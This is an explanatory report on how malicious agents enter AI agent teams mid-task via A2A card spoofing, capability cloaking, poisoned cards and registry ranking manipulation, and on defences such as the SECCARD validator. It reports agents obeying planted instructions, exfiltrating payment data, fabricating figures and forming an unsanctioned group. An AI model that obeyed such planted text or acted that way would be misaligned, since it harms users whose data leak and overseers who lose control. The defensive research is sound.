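# Malicious agents added to AI agent teams during a task: how they enter, change plans and can be kept out

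## Agent teams and the threat of an added member

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a task by making a plan, using tools and exchanging messages with people or other programs. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study that the Australian government commissioned, adds to this definition that humans specify the goals while the program directs its own actions. For larger jobs, developers combine several agents, each with its own speciality, and let them divide the work.

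Such a group usually needs an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task, chooses the members of a team and assigns their work. A task-specific team is a group of agents that an orchestrator assembles for one task and dissolves afterwards. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a whitepaper that Microsoft's AI Red Team published in April 2025, Bryan, Severi and colleagues call a system hierarchical if it has a planning agent at the top. In collaborative systems, the agents have roughly equal rank and aim at consensus. In distributive ones, the agents come from separate systems. Real teams can mix these types.

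In a fixed team, the developer chooses the members before the run starts, so a security reviewer can read the whole list and consider what each member could do to the others. Dynamic team formation means choosing, adding or replacing members while the task is running. This can carry fairly little risk, as when the orchestrator creates an extra specialist from its own operator's templates, because one operator still controls every member. Admitting an agent that a stranger built and runs is much riskier. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that ordinary threat modelling assumes a stable set of components, and that nobody can work through every combination of agents when the combinations form only at runtime.

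In an invented example, an aid organisation has to send water filters, tents and refrigerated vaccines to a flooded region. Its orchestrator assembles four specialist agents, for supplies, transport, warehousing and the budget. No attacker controls any of them. They exchange messages and draft a plan. Then the transport agent finds that the fastest route crosses a border, and no member of the team covers customs. The orchestrator searches outside the organisation, finds an agent whose agent card (a machine-readable file in which an agent states its identity, skills and address) fits the need, and admits it as the fifth specialist. The new agent receives the part of the draft plan it needs to advise on the shipment, and the other four revise their work based on its answers about permits and crossings.

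A genuine customs agent would fill a gap that the team's designers did not foresee. But the agent could also be an inserted agent, meaning one under an attacker's control that joins a team during execution. Without breaking into anything, it could report that the chosen crossing is closed to medical goods, or that only one broker can clear the vaccines, and the shipment would go another way or through another company. Customs specialists exist to supply this kind of information, so the orchestrator would have little reason to be suspicious from the message alone.

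### Adding an agent, taking one over, planting text

An attacker could also reroute those vaccines without adding an agent. The attacker could take over a member that the orchestrator admitted in good faith, for instance by feeding the transport agent instructions that override its operator's, which would make it a compromised member. Or the attacker could leave the team's membership and software alone and plant text where an honest member will read it, such as a line on a port authority's web page addressed to any AI program that retrieves the page. This is commonly called indirect prompt injection, and Microsoft calls it cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA. It works because, as Bryan and colleagues put it, an agent cannot distinguish instructions from data.

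Planted text is also the only one of these attacks with an experiment in their whitepaper. The researchers gave an email assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a memory it could read and write. They then sent it a poisoned email, before any others, with an instruction to forward messages about internal code to an outside address. The assistant complied in 4 of 10 cases, and in the other 6 it had not checked its memory before replying. When the researchers told it to check its memory first, it forwarded the messages more than 80% of the time. The attack targeted a single assistant and no agent was added during the test, so the figures do not measure agent insertion.

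Each attack gets past a different check. The natural point to stop an inserted agent is the decision to admit it. The orchestrator was right to admit the transport agent that was later compromised, so only that agent's later behaviour can reveal the attack. In the case of the poisoned web page, every member is what it claims to be, so even the strictest identity check would pass the whole team.

These categories overlap. Microsoft's definition of a compromised agent covers any existing agent that has received an attacker's instructions, and planted text is one way to deliver them. If an instruction planted in a web page is stored in the agent's memory, the result is a takeover. Bryan and colleagues also list two attacks that resemble insertion. In "agent provisioning poisoning", the attacker tampers with the process that deploys new agents, so that a legitimate member arrives with harmful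 instructions. Their example is a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a specific pattern in the user's request triggers its harmful behaviour. In "agent impersonation", the attacker's agent takes the name of an existing one. For example, a second "security_agent" appears and receives the work meant for the original. The false customs agent doesn't need to impersonate another agent, since its name, address and operator can all be real and only its statements about customs need to be false.

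A model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it) is harder to classify. Suppose an honest freight company builds its customs agent on a free public model without knowing that it has a backdoor. The company is not an attacker, but its agent brings the attacker's hidden behaviour into the team. A check on who operates the agent would miss the backdoor because the operator is legitimate.

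### From outsider to member

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a structured review of a research field), surveyed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They describe an attacker first by one of four starting positions.

| Position | What the attacker controls | In the relief team |
|---|---|---|
| External | Content or services outside the system | The port authority's web page |
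| User | Input through an authorised user's interface | The account of the aid worker who requests the shipment |
| Member | One or more of the participating agents | The customs agent after admission |
| Infrastructure | Shared components, such as the coordinator, the message router or stored state | The orchestrator, or the store that holds the draft plan |

Insertion has no row in this table because it moves an attacker from one row to another. Before admission, whoever runs the false customs agent is an external adversary with an internet service that the relief team may never use. After admission, the same person holds a member's position without having taken over anyone's software. Outside text reaches the team only when a member retrieves it, and a well-designed agent will treat it as material to examine, whereas a member's message arrives as a colleague's contribution. A member also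 receives messages. In their threat model, Ko and colleagues assume that a malicious agent can see whatever messages the collaboration's policy lets it see, and that one such agent is enough to exploit any of their seven challenges.

Limited evidence suggests that agents trust each other more than they trust documents. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey of threats and defences by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), cites tests by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 94.4% of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and 100% to attacks that exploit trust between agents. The gap is small, and neither figure measures what happens when a running team admits a new member.

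Yang and colleagues warn that what an attacker can do depends on more than position. Members differ in whether they can alter shared state, call powerful tools, change the membership or pass authority on. A malicious customs agent that is allowed to recruit other agents or book freight can do more harm than one that is only allowed to answer questions. The benefit of adding a member also depends on where the attacker starts. An attacker who already controls the orchestrator can rewrite the plan directly and gains little from a new member, while for an outsider, getting one admitted may be the entire goal.

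In control-flow hijacking, which the review covers in detail, honest members of the team relay outside content until it reaches an agent that can run code or send email. Each handover looks valid to the two agents involved, and the violation shows only when someone traces the full chain. The attacker stays outside the team throughout, whereas a malicious agent added to the team takes part in the handovers and can respond to what the team does next. A web page can't respond this way unless its author keeps rewriting it.

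Yang and colleagues use the term "admission" for everything that enters a system, whether new agents, users, outside data or messages. This suits a general framework but is too broad for the relief team, because refusing a stranger's agent and filtering a web page are different jobs. For systems that change during a run, Yang and colleagues argue that a threat model should track changes in membership and authority throughout the execution, as well as describe where the attacker began. Researchers have had little occasion to do this, since 42 of the 44 evaluation works in the review kept membership fixed.

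### Three names and the evidence behind them

Microsoft calls this threat "agent injection". Bryan and colleagues define it as "the introduction of new malicious agents into an existing multi-agent system", with the aim of acting maliciously or harming the system. They expect it where users have broad, direct access to the agents and where the system allows new agents, and they rate its possible impact as equal to that of a compromised agent. The definition does not restrict when agents are added or who owns the agents.

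Their two sample cases show how much it covers. In one, the attacker gains access to the system's code and adds a new agent. The operator deploys the altered code, and the attacker then extracts forbidden data by asking the new agent a prepared question. In the other, the attacker adds ten agents to a system that decides by consensus and instructs them all to vote the same way. This is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker appears as many separate participants, and it biases the outcome on every run. In both cases, someone tampers with an existing system, and in the first, the attacker had access to the infrastructure before any new agent existed. Neither case depends on an orchestrator that seeks help during a task.

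Ko and colleagues use the term "unvetted dynamic grouping" for agents from different organisations forming temporary teams as a task demands and then disbanding, which may bring in models or agents that nobody has vetted. This can be a problem without an attacker, because combinations of unfamiliar agents can have unpredictable effects even if none of them is malicious. They include a malicious newcomer only as an example, in which a compromised model joins the team, or the orchestrator selects it, and it leaks data or sabotages the task when triggered. They add that frameworks that vet models by scanning them for malware at loading produce both false alarms and misses.

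Chhabra and colleagues rearrange those seven challenges into six classes according to what an attacker would do. Unvetted grouping becomes "coordination manipulation", in which someone introduces malicious or unverified agents into a task-specific team at runtime. They add a second step, recursive delegation, in which a compromised agent hands parts of its work to further agents and so extends the attacker's influence. For example, the false customs agent might pass the inspection paperwork to a subcontractor that the same attacker runs. Of the three definitions, this one is closest to an inserted agent because it includes both an attacker and entry at runtime.

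Two of the survey's descriptions of how a malicious agent joins a team are outside its category of coordination manipulation. One, the most concrete in the survey, is under attacks on A2A, a protocol that agents use to find one another and delegate tasks. An agent sends out a request for a service that can summarise email, the attacker forges the reply, and a malicious agent enters the workflow. The other, in a passage on impersonation, describes attackers gaining entry by posing as trusted collaborators.

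The two academic papers seem to contradict each other on whether there is evidence for this threat. In a table of seven challenges, Ko and colleagues mark five, including unvetted dynamic grouping, as not evidenced by prior work. Their paper is a Perspective that describes plausible attacks and proposes metrics, and it reports no experiment that would supply the missing evidence. Chhabra and colleagues, however, write that the introduction of malicious agents at runtime is "evidenced by backdoor attacks", and cite four works.

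Those four works are about models, not about an orchestrator choosing a member or a team changing its plan. Yan and colleagues (2023) wrote about backdooring language models that have been through instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. Jia, Liu and Gong (2022) wrote about backdoors in pre-trained encoders, components that convert raw input into a form other models can use. Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote about detecting backdoors in language-processing models. The fourth work is a March 2025 notice from the software company JFrog about working with Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, to expose malicious models. The four works support the narrower claim that a component can arrive with harmful behaviour hidden inside it. This is an important part of insertion, but the cross in the earlier table is the fairer description of the evidence at the time.

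Microsoft compiled the taxonomy from red-team tests of its own agents, reviews by teams across the company and interviews with outside practitioners. For agent injection, the whitepaper gives the two sample cases but no measurements. The red team published a revision in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the first version as "largely forward-looking" and reports on twelve months of tests against deployed systems. The testers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, and planted text remained their most reliable way in. The reported findings do not include agent injection. Perhaps few of the tested systems would admit an outsider's agent, in which case the lack of such a finding is weak evidence that the attack is difficult.

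The revision adds seven failure modes. One, "inter-agent trust escalation", describes what an inserted agent might try next. A compromised agent claims a false identity or larger permissions, and the orchestrator accepts the claim without checking it. Attackers already put harmful components where users of agents will pick them up. For example, 336 malicious plugins, including credential stealers posing as trading bots, turned up in the add-on skills marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026. Those plugins were tools, however, whereas the customs agent would be a team member whose answers the other four specialists build into the plan.

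## How a team is formed while a task is running

The relief team's orchestrator found its customs agent by searching outside the organisation. It could instead have written a description of the job and started a new agent to do it, or picked a specialist from a pool of agents whose earlier work it knew. It could also have left the problem to the transport agent, which might have found its own help. These four methods differ in who chooses the new agent and what information they use, so an attacker has to get in at a different place for each.

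This problem predates language models. Reid Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) describes a network of programs that share out work through bidding. A program with a task to hand out, called the manager, sends the others a description of the task, the conditions for bidding and a deadline. Programs that could do the work reply with bids describing their relevant abilities, and the manager awards the contract to the most suitable bidder. That contractor may then divide its task and become a manager itself by announcing the parts. *Tasks for Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) classes the protocol as one-to-many negotiation, in which one party deals with several others at once.

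In a contract net, the manager relies on what bidders say about themselves. This did little harm in Smith's network, where all the programs were cooperating on the same problem, and later research mostly kept the assumption that agents cooperate. *The Composition and Formation of Effective Teams. Computer Science meets Psychology* (Andrejczuk, Berger and colleagues, 2016) found that computer scientists had concentrated on cooperative agents with a common goal. Researchers typically treated the agents' abilities as known, and often recorded each skill as either present or absent. One project in the review, by Peleteiro and colleagues (2015), used a contract net to assemble a team with every skill the task needs and the best possible reputation, which gives the manager some information beyond the bidders' own claims.

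### Writing a role and starting an agent for it

An orchestrator can create its own specialist instead of trusting another agent's bid for the work. It works out from the task which expertise is missing, writes a role ("you advise on customs rules for medical goods") and starts a new copy of a language model with that role as its instructions.

AutoAgents, which Chen, Dong and colleagues published in 2023, was an early framework for forming a team of agents. A planner agent drafts a list of expert roles and a work plan. One observer agent criticises the roles and another criticises the plan, and the planner revises the draft. The new agents then carry out the plan. AutoAgents therefore fits the team to the task but chooses its members before the work begins. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an Anthropic research feature that chooses them during the run. A lead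 agent splits a question into parts and starts subagents to search in parallel. It gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. After reading their findings, it can start more subagents.

The new agent works from the role that the orchestrator writes for it, and it can use whatever tools and data the system connects to it. Outside agents cannot apply to join, so an attacker has to influence the material from which the orchestrator makes the agent: the underlying model, the operator's templates, or text that the orchestrator has read. Suppose an attacker plants a false statement on the port authority's web page that only one broker may clear vaccines. If the orchestrator copies this into the customs agent's role, the agent receives the false claim as part of its instructions and serves the attacker, even though the organisation made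 the agent itself.

### Choosing from a known pool

With a pool, candidates exist before the task starts, and the orchestrator can consult their records. DyLAN (short for Dynamic LLM-Agent Network), by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), turns the record into a number. The candidates first work on a task together for several rounds, and each one rates the answers it received from the round before. DyLAN then passes credit backwards from the last round to the first. In symbols, if *w*(*i*, *j*) is the rating that agent *j* gave to agent *i*'s answer, the score of agent *i* in round *t* is

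*s*(*i*, *t*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) × *s*(*j*, *t* + 1),

where the sum runs over all the agents *j* that read the answer. Praise from an agent that itself contributed a lot therefore counts for more. For example, if two agents with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 gave the customs agent's answer ratings of 0.5 and 0.25, the customs agent would score 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for that round. DyLAN adds up each agent's scores over the rounds and keeps the agents with the highest totals. During the later work, a ranking model can also drop weak performers between rounds, so the membership does change in the middle of a run, but only by shrinking.

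Here, a scoring rule chooses agents based on evidence of their past work, and the chosen agents read one another's answers as they work. An attacker needs an agent with a good record in the pool before the task begins. The agent could earn that record by doing useful work until the attacker needs it. During that time it would also rate other agents, which would give it some influence over which of its rivals are kept.

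Products often keep a pool of agents without scoring them. Since July 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has let users save specialist subagents as files, and the main agent picks among them by reading their descriptions. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the body that standardises internet protocols, uses the term "curated set" for the most controlled version of this, in which a company ships an application with a bundle of subagents it has selected. The bundle may contain the agents themselves or only references to them. References are less secure because whoever runs a referenced agent can change it after the company has approved it.

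### Finding an agent outside

No pool of agents covers every task, and the relief team's pool had no agent for customs. Chen and colleagues (2015), whose work Andrejczuk and colleagues review, studied settings in which new agents and new tasks keep appearing. Agents facing a new task preferred working with unknown agents to working with familiar ones whose abilities did not fit. This preference is sensible, but it also gives a stranger's agent a way to join the team.

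In the systems that Jimenez and colleagues survey, an agent can search for more tools and partners while it works. It plans, acts, checks the results and repeats. If the tools and partners it has are not enough, it queries a directory and adds what it finds to its working set. The orchestrator still makes the choice, but it relies on a description that the candidate's operator wrote.

How dangerous this is depends largely on who controls the directory. A company's administrator may control the whole list of agents on its network. An orchestrator may look up only the agent of a partner already chosen, such as a particular hotel chain. Several organisations may form a consortium and share their listings. The least restricted case is a search of the open internet, where anyone can offer an agent. An agent found there may point to further agents, so the range of possible members grows during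 the task.

Internet of Agents, a research framework by Chen, You and colleagues (2024), brought this kind of search to teams built on language models. Agents register descriptions of their abilities with a server, and other agents look them up by meaning instead of by address. An agent that finds suitable partners can open a group chat with them, and members can search again and open a smaller group for part of the work, so membership grows during a task. Internet of Agents, AutoAgents and DyLAN were not security studies, and we can't infer from their performance results how such teams would cope with a malicious member.

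Companies have since built directories too. Google Cloud's Agent Registry checks that each submitted card follows the required format, accepts files of up to 10 kilobytes and indexes the listed skills for keyword search, according to the documentation page *JSON schemas*. A well-formed card for the false customs agent could pass this format check. In Cisco's directory, a client asks for a skill from a fixed list of categories, receives the identifiers of matching records and the addresses of the servers that hold them, and then fetches the records from those servers.

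### The Agent2Agent protocol, step by step

Google's registry and the forged reply mentioned earlier both concern A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol. Google released it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) reports that version 1.0 became final in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. The relief team would search through A2A as follows.

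1. **Finding the address.** The orchestrator needs to know where the customs agent's card is. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists three sources: a fixed path on the agent's own web domain, a catalogue, or an address that someone configured in advance. It does not prescribe one.
2. **Fetching the card.** The orchestrator requests the file, and the server that hosts the agent returns it. The card is normally public, because new clients have to be able to read it.
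3. **Reading and choosing.** The orchestrator's software puts the card's free text into the context of its language model, alongside the task. The model decides whether to use the agent.
4. **Choosing a connection.** The card lists the agent's network interfaces in order of preference, and the orchestrator takes the first one that it supports. If the card demands a login, the orchestrator has to obtain the credentials through some other channel.
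5. **Sending the work.** The orchestrator sends a message, which can contain text, files and structured data. The customs agent either answers directly or opens a task with an identifier of its own.
6. **Following the task.** The orchestrator polls for news, keeps a connection open or gives the agent an address for notifications. The agent can finish, fail or refuse. It can also pause to request more information or an authorisation. Any finished product, such as a list of permits, comes back as an "artifact".

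*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) places the critical boundary at the third step, where text from an outsider enters the orchestrator's model before the outsider's agent has done any work. A manipulated card can therefore influence which agent the orchestrator chooses.

An A2A card has 14 fields, eight of them compulsory. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues mark four as free text that a language model reads: the agent's name, its description, its skills and the organisation that provides it. The skills take up most of the space, since each has a name, a description, optional tags and examples of requests. The specification's sample card, for an imaginary route planner, describes a skill that accounts for traffic, road closures and a preference for avoiding tolls, and gives a sample request for a drive to San Francisco airport. Ghumare compares these examples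 to product copy because they help decide whether the agent is given any work. The protocol attaches no fixed meaning to a skill, so two agents can both claim "customs clearance" and mean quite different services. As Ghumare notes, matching a task to an agent therefore depends on a model's judgement or a routing table that the developer writes.

The login requirements on a card state what a caller must present to use the agent. They protect the customs agent from unknown clients but don't protect the relief team from an unknown customs agent. They are also optional, since an agent's operator can choose not to authenticate callers. The specification recommends that the orchestrator check the certificate of the agent's server, which ties the connection to a web domain. However, an attacker who has registered a domain can get a valid certificate for it.

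Card signatures are also optional. A provider may sign a card cryptographically, and the specification recommends that a client verify at least one signature before trusting the card. Some frameworks leave both signing and verifying to the developer. In AG2, an open-source framework for building agent teams, they are separate settings that developers have to switch on, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. A signature can show that the card has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it, but not that the customs advice will be honest.

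The protocol specifies almost nothing about how to find agents. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* describes how a client might query a catalogue for a skill, but treats how agents get into the catalogue as outside the protocol's scope. Developers are still proposing common formats. One proposal from 2026, summarised in specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, would have each web domain publish a single file listing all its agents and tools. Until a standard like this is widely adopted, each team's developer decides which directory to trust.

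Few agents run by strangers can be found on the open web so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The count is a lower bound on A2A use, since the probe could not detect agents in private catalogues or on company networks, but it suggests that open search among unknown agents was still unusual. The software for such searches is ready, however. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that developers using its Agent Framework could expose any of their agents through A2A, so that compatible clients written in any language could discover and contact them.

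After the orchestrator selects the customs agent, A2A does not automatically give the agent access to the team's conversation, memory or plan. The agent sees what the orchestrator sends it. But it can pause its task and ask for more information, and a request for the cargo list or the recipient's address would look normal coming from a customs specialist. The orchestrator cannot see the customs agent's tools, model or reasoning.

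The protocol also has no operation for joining or leaving a team. Its operations cover sending messages, following and cancelling tasks, managing notifications and fetching a fuller card. An outside agent becomes a member in practice when the orchestrator keeps consulting it and passes its answers to the other agents. The orchestrator's developer has to build any record of which agents belong to the team and since when.

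### A member brings in its own helper

Once the customs agent has the job, it may decide that it needs an inspection specialist. Contract Net already allowed this, since any contractor could become a manager. The customs agent then chooses the specialist using its own directories and standards, and the orchestrator may have no part in the choice.

How much the helper sees depends on the framework. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents that OpenAI released in March 2025, lets one agent transfer the conversation to another in a "handoff". In the original version, the receiving agent could read the entire conversation so far unless the developer filtered it. The developer also listed the possible recipients in advance, so an agent could choose which of them took over but could not add one that was not on the list. With A2A, the customs agent can contact any agent its own operator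 permits. The helper sees only what the customs agent forwards, but the relief organisation does not control what it forwards.

The organisation also may not know that a member has hired a subcontractor. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the orchestrator cannot observe what that agent calls while it works. If an honest customs agent hires a dishonest inspector, the orchestrator receives the inspector's claims under the customs agent's name. An attacker can therefore avoid the orchestrator's checks by looking for the member with the laxest standards for subcontractors. Recursive delegation makes entry even easier for an attacker who already controls a member, because that member can hire other malicious agents.

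Requests for permission can travel back up the same chain. If the inspector agent needs access to a government system, it can ask the customs agent, which can ask the orchestrator, each pausing its task until someone further up grants or refuses the request. According to the specification, credentials sent back through the chain may be exposed to every agent along the way, so it recommends delivering them directly to the agent that asked. This protects the credential in transit, but the person who approves the request still has to decide whether to trust an inspector agent that nobody in the relief organisation chose.

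Agents can also form a group without anyone choosing its members. In July 2026, according to the evaluation organisation METR, hundreds of OpenAI agents under test joined a group effort that nobody had set up. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the setting as one meant to keep the agents independent. OpenAI itself was running the agents, and no attacker had inserted any of them.

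## How a malicious agent gets chosen for a team

An orchestrator that searches outside its own organisation usually has no information about a candidate except the agent card its operator wrote, so an attacker can influence the choice with text alone. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* compares agent cards to business cards, since anyone can print one that says they are a doctor.

An attacker can give a malicious agent a card that copies the identity of an agent the team already trusts. The card can also list skills that the agent lacks or omit abilities that it has. An attacker can word the card so that a search engine or a language model ranks the agent above better candidates. Sometimes the card is accurate, but the agent's underlying model, which works well, has a hidden backdoor. Of these methods, proof of identity would expose only the copied identity.

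### Posing as a trusted agent

The simplest impersonation uses a web domain whose name resembles a real company's. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes a forged card at such an address. An orchestrator that trusts the card then sends its tasks, with any confidential data they contain, to the attacker's server. The attacker could instead tamper with the system that matches web addresses to servers, so that requests for the genuine address reach a false server. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe a attack that is harder to catch, in which the attacker breaks into a legitimate provider's domain and replaces the card there. A list of approved providers doesn't stop this attack, because the provider is on the list.

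*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models spot a forged card, as part of a wider set of attacks on A2A. The main test system was built from the A2A project's official samples. It had a host agent, which acted as the orchestrator, and three remote agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. There were separate versions for travel, healthcare and finance.

Two of their six attacks affect which agents are admitted. In card spoofing, an agent uses a forged card to impersonate another, and in capability cloaking, an agent hides what it can do. The other four attacks come later in a task. Cycle overflow traps agents in a loop of revising each other's answers, and half-open task flooding fills the system with tasks that wait for input that never comes. Agent-side request forgery gives an agent a link that makes it fetch internal data, and artifact-triggered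 script injection returns a document with code that runs in the user's browser. Of these four, only script injection needed a malicious agent, because the other three started from a user's messages. Every attack except card spoofing succeeded in 100% of trials in all three domains.

In the spoofing test, a language model had to pick the one genuine card from among ten near-copies. Each near-copy differed from the genuine card in a single field, such as a changed web address or a name with one letter replaced by a lookalike from another alphabet. Averaged over several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1, the attack succeeded in 82.0% of travel trials, 81.6% of healthcare trials and 82.8% of finance trials. Grok 4 was the most resistant.

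These rates are mostly close to what random choice would produce, so they are less alarming than they look. A model choosing at random among eleven cards would miss the genuine one about 91% of the time, and the tested models did only slightly better. With three near-copies, the attack succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 75% expected by chance. With seven, it succeeded 95% of the time, somewhat more than the 88% expected by chance.

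Many of the wrong choices would also have been harmless. Only one of the nine kinds of alteration that Li and colleagues list changes the agent's web address, so a model that picked a card with a different version number would still have sent the work to the genuine agent. The test shows that language models overlook small differences between cards, but it doesn't measure how often real work would reach an attacker. The models also made a one-off choice from a list, and no agent joined a running team.

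### Claiming too much, or declaring too little

An attacker competing with genuine customs specialists may not have a good customs agent, but can still claim to have one. *Agent In the Middle*, from the security company LevelBlue, describes an extreme version of this. A LevelBlue consultant set up four dummy agents and asked the host agent to convert pounds into dollars. One was a currency converter. Another had a card saying that it could do everything well and should always be chosen. The host's model identified the currency converter as directly relevant in its reasoning, but chose the agent that was supposed to do everything.

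This was a single query in a vendor's demonstration, and the card was crude. The card also combined a false claim with an instruction, so we can't tell which one decided the outcome. The consultant tried it because he imagined an attacker who has already taken over one agent and rewrites its card to draw in tasks meant for the others. A compromised agent that handles only part of the work could use this method to see much more of it.

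In capability cloaking, by contrast, an agent has at least one ability that its card doesn't declare. For instance, the false customs agent's card might list advice on permits but omit that the agent copies every cargo list to a third party. Li and colleagues put one cloaked agent into an otherwise honest team and gave the team ordinary tasks. The agent made up its answers and multiplied every figure by between 100 and 1,000. The team's score fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

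Li and colleagues counted the attack as successful whenever the system failed to detect the cloaked agent, and it succeeded every time, even though the agent's instructions required a banner on each answer stating that the data were made up. However, the test agent lied rather than using a hidden ability such as copying files, so it only partly matches the definition. The team was also fixed, with the cloaked agent in place from the start, so the experiment measured the damage after a bad admission without testing whether an orchestrator could be persuaded to make one.

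The results were similar on ANP, another protocol that lets agents find one another, where spoofing succeeded 98% of the time and cloaking every time. Li and colleagues also tested a defence by placing NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commercial-grade filter, between the user and the system. It cut the success rate of forged requests to between 23% and 48% but left that of script injection above 90%. They report no guardrail results for spoofing or cloaking, so it is unclear whether such a filter helps stop malicious agents from being chosen.

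### Cards that give orders

A card can do harm even if the orchestrator never relies on its claims. The network-testing company Keysight simulated a hotel-booking service in *Agent Card Poisoning*, a demonstration that also promotes its test product. The host agent collected and stored remote agents' cards in advance. When a user asked for a room, the host gave its language model the request, all the stored cards and a list of tools, one of which could send data to any web address. The model followed instructions hidden in the description on a hotel agent's card and sent the booking details, including the payment card details, to the attacker's address. It then passed the booking to the hotel agent as usual.

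In this attack, the data left before the hotel agent had received any work. The host showed the model every stored agent card, so in principle a malicious agent would only need to be listed to steal data, even if it was never chosen. Keysight gives no success rate. The host's unusually broad tools also made the theft easy. If the host had lacked a tool for sending data to arbitrary addresses, the same instructions could at most have changed the plan or the choice of agent.

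Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar (2026) tested attacks on this choice in a controlled testbed. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report that the experiment showed manipulated cards can redirect orchestrators to an attacker's server, and that it compared ways of detecting such cards. Like Keysight, the conference talk *One Agent to Rule Them All* traces the weakness to the decision to include outsiders' text in the delegating agent's instructions.

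### Climbing the ranking

Before a model can choose a card, a search has to find it. The best measurements of how an attacker can influence a search come from registries of skill packages, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to handle a type of task. These packages are separate from the skills that an A2A card lists. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) took 100 packages from ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent framework, and changed only the text file that describes each package.

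Many registries convert the search query and each package's description into lists of numbers and rank packages by how closely the lists match. Saha and colleagues used an automated search to find about 20 word fragments for each package, roughly 1% of the file's length, and adding them brought its description closer to a query such as "travel". In the strongest version of the attack, the altered package scored higher than the original 86% of the time. It reached the top three in its category in 56% of cases, compared with about 15% expected by chance.

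ClawHub also takes popularity into account, so they repeated the test with a score modelled on the marketplace's own:

score = word match + closeness of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads).

Because the score uses the logarithm of downloads, the first 100 downloads add about as much as the next 10,000. A new package therefore needs few downloads, real or fake, to catch up with established ones. Altered packages with an average number of downloads beat the baseline in 74% of cases. New packages with no downloads beat it in 94% of cases at launch and 40% an hour later.

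For the attack to work, an agent must find the attacker's package and then choose it over its rivals. Saha and colleagues offered agents two packages with identical functions, one of which had a manipulated description. Across four models, the agents picked that package in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if wording made no difference.

An orchestrator that searches for agents by meaning, as in the Internet of Agents framework, could be open to the same manipulation. Google's agent registry searches by keyword, so word fragments tuned for closeness of meaning would probably help an attacker less there. In both cases, the orchestrator's model still chooses an agent by reading descriptions, which was the step where rewording alone worked.

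### Manipulated cards on the web, and a tool to catch them

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for manipulation in the 310 cards they found by probing 36.1 million domains. Two annotators labelled every card separately and agreed on 300. After discussing the other 10, they classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. In one example of manipulation, the description of a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein includes, among its advertising claims, the claim that Einstein should be the top recommendation for such work. This reads like marketing copy but is aimed at models that recommend agents. The annotators judged only the cards' contents, so the labels don't show whether any of the agents misbehaved.

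Guirao Aguilera and colleagues derived ten types of manipulation from these cards and earlier research. They also built a validator, SECCARD, that checks a card before the orchestrator uses it. SECCARD first confirms that the card has the fields A2A requires. It then applies fixed rules to detect warning signs, such as superlatives, invisible characters, private network addresses or skills that don't fit the agent's description. Each sign adds points, and SECCARD labels a card suspicious at 3 to 7 points and malicious at 8 or more.

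Rules cannot distinguish an exaggerated skill from a real one, so SECCARD also has a language model judge the card's text. This model has no tools or memory, so an attacker whose card manipulates it still cannot use it to act on the orchestrator. Each operator decides how to combine the two results and what to do with suspicious cards.

The test of the judge used 60 benign cards from the web and ten manipulated versions of each, one for every type. The table shows how many of the manipulated cards the best and the worst of nine language models caught.

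| Manipulation | What the card contains | GPT-5.5 | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Direct instructions to the orchestrator's model | 100% | 52% |
| Ranking manipulation | Superlatives, unsupported figures, comparisons with rivals | 100% | 23% |
| Evaluator manipulation | Requests for a favourable verdict from a security checker | 97% | 20% |
| Skill deception | Misleading or exaggerated skills | 98% | 13% |
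| Skill chaining | Skills that look harmless singly but are dangerous together | 98% | 28% |
| Out-of-context skills | Skills that don't fit the agent's purpose, such as a weather agent that trades cryptocurrency | 95% | 18% |
| URL pivot | Addresses that lead somewhere unexpected | 93% | 53% |
| Unicode tricks | Look-alike or invisible characters | 100% | 43% |
| Context pollution | Large amounts of harmless text around an instruction | 92% | 58% |
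| Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory information | 97% | 27% |

Overall, GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). It did less well on the 310 cards as they appeared on the web, where it caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, so an orchestrator that relied on it would turn away almost half of the honest candidates.

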